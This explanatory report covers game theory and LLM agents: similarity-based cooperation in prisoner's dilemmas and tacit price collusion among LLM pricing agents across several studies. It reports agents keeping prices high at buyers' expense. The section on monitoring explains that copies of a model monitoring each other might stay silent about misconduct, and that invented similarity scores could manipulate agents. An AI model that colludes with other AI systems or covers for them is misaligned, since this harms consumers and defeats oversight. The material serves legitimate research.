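Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a high payoff. When a player faces a near-copy, cooperating is good evidence that the other is cooperating too, so the player can expect about 3 points from cooperating and about 1 from defecting. The writer Douglas Hofstadter defended a similar idea, superrationality, in which equally rational players expect to choose alike and so pick the action that is best if everyone takes it.

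Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses Newcomb's problem to explain the disagreement between evidential and causal theory. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a nearly perfect predictor expected you to take only box B, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Evidential theory recommends taking only box B, because people who do so nearly always get the million. Causal theory recommends taking both, because the predictor has already filled the boxes and box A adds $1,000 whatever is in box B. In the dilemma, the copy's choice corresponds to the prediction.

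The textbook strategic optimizer follows causal decision theory, since it treats the other players' actions as independent of its own. An agent that follows evidential decision theory may care just as much about its own points and still cooperate.

### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for players who are neither independent nor exact copies. Suppose both players use strategy s, and one considers switching to another strategy, t. That player expects the other to make the same switch with probability b and otherwise to stay with s. Strategy s is a similarity equilibrium if no switch would raise the player's expected payoff:

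payoff of s against s ≥ (1 − b) × payoff of t against s + b × payoff of t against t

When b = 0, the other player never follows, and the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b = 1, the other player always follows, so both must use the shared strategy that earns the most.

Suppose first that players in the dilemma consider only complete switches from one action to the other. Mutual cooperation is stable if 3 ≥ 5(1 − b) + b, which means b is at least 1/2. Mutual defection is stable if 1 ≥ 3b, which means b is at most 1/3. The cooperation threshold is the same as in the repeated game with grim trigger, with the probability of another round in place of b.

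The definition also allows partial switches, which make both conditions stricter. A cooperator could start defecting in a small share of cases, say 1 percent. It would then gain 2 points about 1 percent of the time by defecting alone. It would lose 3 points about b percent of the time, when the other defects alone. The two players would almost never defect together. This switch pays if 2 > 3b, so mutual cooperation is fully stable only when b is at least 2/3. By the same reasoning, a defector who occasionally cooperates loses 1 point each time and gains 4 when the other does so, which makes mutual defection stable only up to b = 1/4. Between these limits, the equilibrium is to cooperate with probability (4b − 1) / (1 + b):

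| Similarity (b) | Probability of cooperating in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 88% |
| 0.67 to 1 | 100% |

Kundu and colleagues' experiments mostly use a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In that game, cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so partial and complete switches have the same threshold. Defection is the only equilibrium when b is below 1/2, and cooperation is the only one when b is above 1/2.

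### Telling models that they are alike

The researchers told nine models to maximize their own points, then told them how similar the other agent's decision-making was to theirs, as a percentage. They collected ten replies at each similarity level from 0 to 100 percent, mostly at low reasoning effort.

| | Similarity not mentioned | As stated similarity rises to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Defects | Switches abruptly to full cooperation |
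| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Defects | Moves gradually to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Moves to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Randomizes | Randomizes, with slightly more cooperation |

The six models in the first three rows all defected at 0 percent similarity and reached full cooperation when similarity was between 60 and 80 percent. Some therefore switched later than the equilibrium threshold of 50 percent.

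How a model interprets the similarity percentage affects where it should switch from defecting to cooperating. Most of the replies that calculated expected payoffs did so as if a player who doesn't match will defect, which gives a threshold of 50 percent. But one reply from Claude Haiku at 80 percent similarity valued cooperating at 1.6 points and defecting at 1.4. Those values are correct if a player who doesn't match does the opposite, so that a defector sometimes meets a cooperator and earns 3. The threshold is then 75 percent.

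Claude's replies also explain its return to defection at 100 percent similarity. In one reply, Claude argued that an identical player would also see that defecting is dominant, so both would defect. This prediction is self-fulfilling, because two copies that reason this way will both defect. GPT-5.4 mini made the same argument.

### Do the models calculate, or respond to a label?

The models' responses to changed payoffs are good evidence that some of them calculate. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperating from 2 points to 5 or 10, while the cooperator still gave up 1 point, the equilibrium threshold fell from 50 percent to 20 or 10 percent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then began to cooperate almost always once similarity reached somewhere between 10 and 30 percent. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 does not change the threshold, and it made no qualitative difference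 to the models' choices.

The models' written reasoning suggests that this cooperation is mostly selfish. Another model classified the arguments in each reply. Arguments for maximizing one's own payoff were common at every level of similarity, superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, and concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent.

Other results suggest that the word "similar" itself affects cooperation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Giving the percentage difference instead of the percentage similarity conveys the same information, but Gemma then cooperated only at 0 percent difference, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

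The clearest failures came when the researchers told the agents that the score compared random coin tosses or die rolls assigned to each of them. Such a score carries no information about how either agent plays. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, and even at a score of 100 percent, DeepSeek cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent. Gemini and Claude treated it much like any other score, evidently working out how to respond to a correlation without checking that one existed.

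The models also did poorly in a three-player public goods game in which each contributed point becomes 1.5 points, split three ways. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 percent of the time, and Claude never cooperated. The threshold for cooperation in this game is still 50 percent similarity. A contributor loses half a point on each point it contributes, and at 50 percent similarity it expects one other player to follow, whose contribution returns half a point. Kundu and colleagues point out that the chance of both other players following is then only 25 percent, but the threshold depends on the expected number of followers because each contribution adds to the total separately. A model that needed much more similarity to cooperate than in the two-player game was therefore probably not using the equilibrium calculation.

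### Scores based on real behavior

A similarity score is useful only if it predicts what the other agent will do in the game at hand. Kundu and colleagues compared five models' answers on four benchmarks, covering personality, moral choices, decision theory and expert knowledge. Agreement was high on all but the expert-knowledge test. When models judged similarity themselves from another model's answers and explanations, they gave high scores on all four benchmarks, including that test.

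The researchers then gave the models these scores before they played the dilemma, where mutual defection earns 1 and mutual cooperation earns 2. Average payoffs ranged from 1.02, when the scores measured agreement on the expert-knowledge test, to 1.80, when the scores were the models' own judgments of each other's explanations on the personality test. The models therefore obtained between 2 and 80 percent of the available gain from cooperation, depending on the score.

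High similarity scores can also make a cooperator easy to exploit. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the five models, gave answers that looked similar to the others' but had defected at every stated level of similarity. An agent that cooperates with it because of a high score earns 0, while GPT-5.4 mini earns 3. Cooperating for that reason is a mistake under evidential as well as causal decision theory, because similar answers to personality questions are poor evidence that two agents will make the same choice.

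### Does more reasoning favor cooperation with a copy?

Kundu and colleagues varied reasoning effort only for Gemini 3 Flash. At low effort, its cooperation rose gradually over several levels of similarity. At high effort, it switched sharply and nearly followed the rule of defecting below 50 percent similarity and cooperating above it. More reasoning moved Gemini away from the Nash prediction when similarity was high and toward it when similarity was low. The result comes from a single model, and the setting without reasoning also used a different prompt, but it is consistent with Gemini calculating more reliably rather than becoming more cooperative in general.

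Comparisons between models also point toward evidential theory. Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) built DTBench, a set of questions about situations like Newcomb's problem. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers, which might ask what causal theory would recommend, and 130 about a model's own attitudes, which might ask what the model would do. Anthropic reports that Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that did better on the questions with correct answers also leaned more toward evidential theory. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic found the same correlation in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

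This is weaker evidence about reasoning than the Gemini comparison. Newer models know more about decision theory and were trained differently, and either difference could shift their attitudes without extra thinking at inference time. Taking only box B also doesn't show that a model accepts evidential decision theory, because functional decision theory, which treats the choices of identical reasoners as logically linked rather than just correlated, leads to the same choice.

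Training could also push models the other way. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning favors causal decision theory, because it selects actions that cause high reward. Suppose developers sample many replies to the dilemma from one model, pair them at random and reinforce those that earn more than average. In any mixed batch, replies that defect earn more than replies that cooperate, so training makes defection more likely, even though the batch would earn more if every reply cooperated. A model trained this way might become better at reasoning and less willing to cooperate with its copies.

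On this evidence, stronger reasoning can lead a model away from the standard prediction, but only if the model accepts that its choice is evidence about the other player's. GPT-5.4 mini didn't accept this, even at 100 percent similarity. If a model starts from causal premises, a longer calculation only confirms that defecting is dominant. Testing whether more reasoning effort changes those premises would require varying effort in several models, including some that start out defecting against copies. In the guessing game, the models that Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested played the equilibrium against copies of themselves, so recognizing a copy didn't lead them away from it.

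### Similarity inside the models

Two models may also play well together because they process text alike, even if neither reasons about their similarity. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* examined this in 23 open-weight models, which form 276 pairs, counting each model paired with itself. The researchers ran the same texts through every model and recorded the internal activations. For each pair, they measured how closely the two models matched in which texts produced similar activations, then averaged this measure over all pairs of layers to get a score between 0 and 1.

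Models from the same family tended to be more alike, but the lowest similarity score, 0.106, was between two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

Pairs of models with more similar activations did better in four games that the researchers classed as cooperative. In one game, a player guesses a secret word from a partner's one-word hint, and the most similar pairs made about 66 percent more correct guesses than the least similar. The overall pattern remained after the researchers controlled for model size and differences in ability. More similar pairs also produced less novel work in creative tasks such as writing stories.

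Much of this is coordination rather than cooperation that requires a sacrifice. In the word game, both players want the guess to be right. In the study's guessing game, players score more the closer they come to two-thirds of the average, so two textbook optimizers who both name 0 get a perfect score. The public goods game is a better test of cooperation because a contributor gets back only 65 cents of each dollar. The link was strongest for similarity in the models' early layers, which the researchers take as a sign that shared word meanings matter. Shared meanings would help with hints, but that is very different from a model concluding that a copy of itself will make the same choice.

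### When cooperation harms others

The payoffs in a dilemma don't include effects on people outside the game. Cooperation between two agents that share a scarce resource may benefit both users and harm nobody. But if the agents are rival sellers, "cooperating" could mean keeping prices high at the buyers' expense. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. Agents that reason evidentially could collude in a single round, without messages, an agreement or any threat of retaliation.

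The same problem arises when developers use one copy of a model to monitor another. Suppose each copy would prefer that neither reports the other's misconduct, although each would gain from reporting. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which reporting counts as defection, and the public is better off if both copies defect. A causal reasoner would report, but an evidential one might stay silent because its silence is evidence that the other copy will too. Anthropic says that a disposition toward evidential decision theory might make it harder to use models to monitor themselves, though it might also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them.

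Using a different model as the monitor may not be enough, because most of the models in these experiments cooperated with any agent described as similar enough. Kundu and colleagues also warn that an attacker could invent a high score to make an agent cooperate when it shouldn't. Developers therefore have reason to withhold similarity scores from agents whose rivalry or independent checking protects outsiders, and to test whether those agents cooperate anyway.

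## Collusion between pricing agents

Textbook strategic optimizers may keep prices high without any agreement, because a seller that undercuts a competitor can start a long price war and lose more than it gains. Language model agents also often set high prices in experiments. It is less clear that they do so for this reason, and the experiments so far don't show that more reasoning raises prices.

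### When undercutting doesn't pay

Suppose n sellers offer the same product and share the market equally. At the monopoly price, which maximizes their joint profit, they earn M per round in total, or M/n each. A seller that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns almost M in that round. If the others then sell at cost forever, it earns nothing afterwards.

As in other repeated games, the best choice depends on how much the future counts. Let δ be the discount factor, the value of a dollar of profit in the next round compared with a dollar now. Keeping the high price is at least as good as undercutting when

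(M/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, and five need at least 0.8. With more sellers, each has a smaller share to protect and more customers to win by undercutting.

If the products differ slightly, an undercutter doesn't win every customer, and a price war still leaves some profit. Let D be the profit from the best undercut, H the profit at the high price and W the profit in each round of a price war. The condition becomes

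δ ≥ (D − H) / (D − W).

Constant competition is also an equilibrium, like constant defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so knowing that agents optimize isn't enough to predict whether prices will be high or low.

### The market and its benchmarks

Most of the experiments use a simulated market from a 2020 study by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. Each unit costs 1 to produce, and a seller who charges p sells this many units:

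100 × e^(4 × (2 − p)) / [1 + the sum of e^(4 × (2 − price)) over all sellers]

The 1 represents people who buy nothing. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The last column of the table applies the condition above, assuming the punishment is a permanent return to the competitive price.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Profit each, competitive | Profit each, monopoly | Lowest δ that sustains the monopoly price |
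|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22.3 | 33.8 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 12.0 | 25.0 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 8.2 | 20.1 | 0.56 |

With two sellers, for example, a seller's best undercut is to 1.66. The seller then earns 41.2 in the first round instead of 33.8, but only 22.3 in each round of the price war that follows.

Researchers usually report a collusion index:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

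The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. A negative value can mean that prices are below the competitive price or so far above the monopoly price that most customers have left.

In Calvano and colleagues' study, sellers used Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error from its own profits. The sellers raised prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts before gradually returning to high prices. Abada and Lambin later showed that similar prices can arise because the algorithms experiment too little. Q-learning needs long and costly training, which makes it impractical for many firms.

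### GPT-4 as a price setter

Language models can set prices without that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in this market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 past rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, plus the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. It didn't know the demand formula and couldn't communicate with the other agent. The researchers chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of the five models they tried that found the best price when it had the market to itself.

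Both versions of the prompt told the agent to maximize long-run profit and explore different strategies. The first also told it not to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales. Neither suggested collusion or retaliation.

Over the last 50 rounds of 21 runs, agents with the second prompt charged 1.69 on average and earned 28.6 per round, which gives a collusion index of about 0.55. Agents with the first prompt charged more and earned close to the monopoly profit. Some charged more than the monopoly price, which is too high even for colluding sellers because both would earn more at a lower price.

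The second prompt's remark about undercutting gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first prompt whether charging less than the competitor usually sells more, the agents said yes all 20 times. The wording evidently changed what the agents emphasized. Wording also had an effect in a separate auction experiment, where two bidders valued an item equally and competition should have left them almost no profit. Agents earned 11.5 percent of the item's value when the prompt mentioned that lower bids mean higher profits, but 0.6 percent when it mentioned that higher bids win more often.

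### Testing the role of price wars

Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans, 239 mentioned price wars, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of the 42 completed runs, replaced an agent's plans with a warning about price wars, and had the agent set that round's price again.

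The new prices were 0.039 higher on average, about 9 percent of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The replacement also erased the agent's insights, which alone could have affected prices. But when the researchers inserted sentences about undercutting and erased the insights in the same way, prices fell by 0.038, so the content of the plans made a difference. This is good evidence that GPT-4 acts on its written plans, but weaker evidence that concern about price wars explains most of the high prices, because the effect is small and the original plans rarely mention price wars.

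High prices are an equilibrium only if agents retaliate strongly enough against price cuts. Fish and colleagues estimated how agents respond to each other's prices in the later rounds. With the first prompt, when a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, an agent lowered its next price by about 1 cent. If the cut lasted, the agent would eventually lower its price by a total of about 2 cents.

The measured retaliation is too weak to stop a textbook optimizer from undercutting, so it can't explain near-monopoly prices. On these estimates, if a seller permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.65, the competitor's price would settle at about 1.87. The seller would earn about 39 per round, compared with 34 at the monopoly price. A large cut might provoke a stronger response than the ordinary price movements in the data, so an effective threat is still possible.

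Fish and colleagues also told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The agents' average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 with the second prompt. But the agents weren't told how strongly to prefer earlier profit. A seller with a discount factor of 0.9 also prefers earlier profit, and 0.9 is far above the threshold of 0.39, so an optimizer could reasonably have kept its prices high.

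### More sellers, and sellers that differ

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, made patience a larger part of the experiment. They built their agents on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and told patient agents to maximize profit over a long horizon and myopic agents to maximize immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
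| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning agent that is still learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 21% |

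The rising threshold for δ fits the collapse with four and five sellers, but it doesn't predict higher prices with three sellers than with two. Part of that increase may come from a wider gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the monopoly price is 31 percent above the competitive price with two sellers, 46 percent with three and 54 percent with four. If Keppo and colleagues' market is similar, prices were about 71 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price with two agents, 78 percent with three and 20 percent with four. Three agents also took longer than two to reach stable prices.

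One myopic seller lowered prices less than theory predicts. In the researchers' model, a single price cut ends cooperation permanently, and a myopic seller always undercuts, so prices should fall to the competitive level. In the experiment, they stayed 10 percent above it.

Four sellers can also sustain high prices with little or no reasoning. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran four-seller markets for 200 rounds with cheap models from four companies. Lee turned reasoning off in Claude and DeepSeek and set it to the minimum in Gemini and GPT. The models wrote short plans and insights for the next round only after giving their price for the current one. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds of 20 runs.

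| Four sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| All Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| All GPT-5 Nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
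| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

GPT-5 Nano's negative index doesn't indicate fierce competition. In 14 of its 20 runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level.

Lee's results count against a general rule that mixing different models protects buyers. On average, markets with different models weren't significantly less collusive than markets with only one. Pairing Gemini with DeepSeek produced a higher collusion index than the average of the two models' single-model markets, while a market with all four models came close to competitive profits. The estimates for individual pairings are uncertain, and none of their differences remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

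Gemini kept prices high when it shared a market with DeepSeek, but it earned less because DeepSeek sold more. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and Gemini seldom cut its price in response. A regulator looking for the seller that raised the price would therefore find one that gained relatively little from it.

### Habit or calculation

Much of the pricing in Lee's markets looks like habit. In all 220 cases, Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude at exactly 2.50. Both then lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped responding to competitors' prices. After that, when newly undercut, Gemini cut its price in the next round only 22 percent of the time and Claude only 18 percent. Prices stayed high even though there was little retaliation to deter undercutting.

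In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at the opening price of 3.00. Each seller earned about 3.4 per round, less than half the 8.2 it would have earned in a permanent price war. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 54 in the first round. Fear of retaliation can't justify staying at 3.00, because even the worst retaliation considered here would have left the sellers better off. The agents nonetheless called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

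High opening prices don't explain every result. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two copies of a small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, started from a history in which both had priced within 5 cents of the competitive level. They charged an average of 1.67 over 300 rounds, with an index of 0.44. When the researchers described the same task in mathematical symbols, without mentioning prices or profits, the average price was 2.83 and the index was −1.31. The model seems to have relied on general knowledge about markets and could not reliably work out a good price from an abstract description.

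The same paper considers the objection that collusion in these experiments is an artifact of small, closed markets, where a prompt to maximize profit repeatedly encourages it. It replies that real markets also have features that make coordination easier, such as stable sets of competitors and predictable demand. That is plausible, but real markets also have changing costs, new entrants and unfamiliar competitors, so simulated prices are poor forecasts of actual ones.

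Price levels can't show whether sellers are tacitly colluding. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) therefore applies three behavioral criteria for collusion, including whether agents punish a competitor who deviates and whether their pricing changes when they become short-sighted. One market had high prices but met none of the criteria, and the study attributes those prices to the market's structure.

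Keppo and colleagues' agents did price differently when told to care only about immediate profit. Two such agents kept prices almost exactly at the competitive level. This is the best evidence here that some agents' high prices depend on future profits. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't establish how the agents decided. The instruction could also have made undercutting more prominent in the agents' reasoning, much as the second GPT-4 prompt did.

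### Does more reasoning raise prices?

None of these experiments varies reasoning effort within one model while keeping the market and prompt the same. The existing comparisons have conflicting results.

Lee's Claude and Gemini markets show that sellers can reach near-monopoly profits with reasoning off or at its minimum. Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, using the first prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, which gives a profit index of about 0.43. GPT-4 had earned close to the monopoly profit with the same prompt. GPT-5.2 also had a different memory system, so its reasoning may not explain the lower prices. The result still counts against the idea that stronger reasoning always leads to more collusion.

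Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine models that all had to reason step by step. The table shows the collusion index for the eight that played with both two and three sellers.

| | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
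| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

The more capable models earned more, but some of that difference comes from basic competence. A seller who earns nothing in the two-seller market has an index of about −1.95, so Llama must have lost money on average by pricing below cost. Better reasoning could raise prices just by preventing such mistakes. GPT-5, a reasoning model, came second in both markets. However, replies were limited to 1,024 tokens, which in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's experiments often cut reasoning models off before they answered.

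Two comparisons of the same or similar models across studies give opposite results for reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an index of 0.79 without reasoning in Lee's four-seller market, but only 0.37 with two sellers and 0.19 with three when Lee and Park had it reason step by step. By contrast, the small DeepSeek-R1 model, which DeepSeek built from a Qwen model, had an index of 0.44 with two sellers, while the ordinary Qwen 2.5 model of the same size had −0.82. The studies also differ in their prompts and in how much price history the agents saw. Lee counted only the last 50 rounds, while Lee and Park averaged over all 300, including the early rounds when sellers were still finding a price.

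*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* argues that reasoning agents are predisposed to collude. Its experiments show that a reasoning model can sustain high prices, but its main results don't compare that model with a similar one without reasoning, so they can't show that reasoning is the cause.

Reasoning could push prices either way. It might help a seller see that a price war would be costly, or notice that its competitor barely retaliates and that undercutting would pay. Researchers could tell these effects apart by running one model at several effort levels against scripted competitors, some that retaliate and some that never do. A better optimizer should keep its price high against competitors that retaliate and undercut those that don't.

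### Changing the goal or the incentives

Developers can also try to change prices by training agents to have different preferences. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on solved examples of simple economic games. One version learned to maximize its own payoff, while the other learned to also consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

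With prompts that implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o set the highest prices, close to the monopoly level. The self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged the least, though still more than the competitive price. With prompts that emphasized competition, the original charged slightly more than the competitive price, the self-interested version matched it, and the moral version charged well below it.

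Making the model more self-interested therefore lowered its prices, possibly because the training games, such as the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, end after one or two moves. A model trained on them may learn to take the best immediate payoff, although a patient optimizer could profit from high prices in a longer game.

The moral version's low prices are also surprising. A seller who asks what would happen if both sellers charged its price should choose the monopoly price, since that maximizes their combined profit. The fine-tuned model may instead have learned to be more considerate in general, including toward buyers.

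Telling agents not to collude gives mixed results. With the small DeepSeek-R1 model, this instruction cut the index from 0.44 to 0.19 and lowered sellers' earnings, but it raised the average price buyers paid from 1.67 to 1.90. The same paper reports that such instructions worked better with GPT-5.4, and Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini also responded to them.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a warning in the prompt with two changes to the market. Garra first used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat Fish and colleagues' experiment and found weaker collusion than with GPT-4. With the first prompt, average prices were above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs, but above the monopoly price in only about 5 percent. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level, so whether this model colluded much depended on the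 prompt's wording.

The warning reduced high prices but didn't eliminate them. Garra then subtracted expected legal damages from the sellers' profits, following a model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, damages affect the price that an established cartel eventually charges because they grow with the overcharge, while a fixed fine has no effect because it is the same at any price. After this change, prices under the first prompt fell close to the competitive level, and the gap between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant.

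Penalties may work this well only if they follow a predictable rule. When a language model acting as a warden decided the fines in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents*, the index fell only from 0.44 to 0.39.

Adding a random entrant, an extra participant that competes for customers, had the strongest effect in Garra's experiment. With both prompts, it pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for the enlarged market. Buyers gain from this in the short run, but sellers who price below that benchmark are not playing the one-round equilibrium either.
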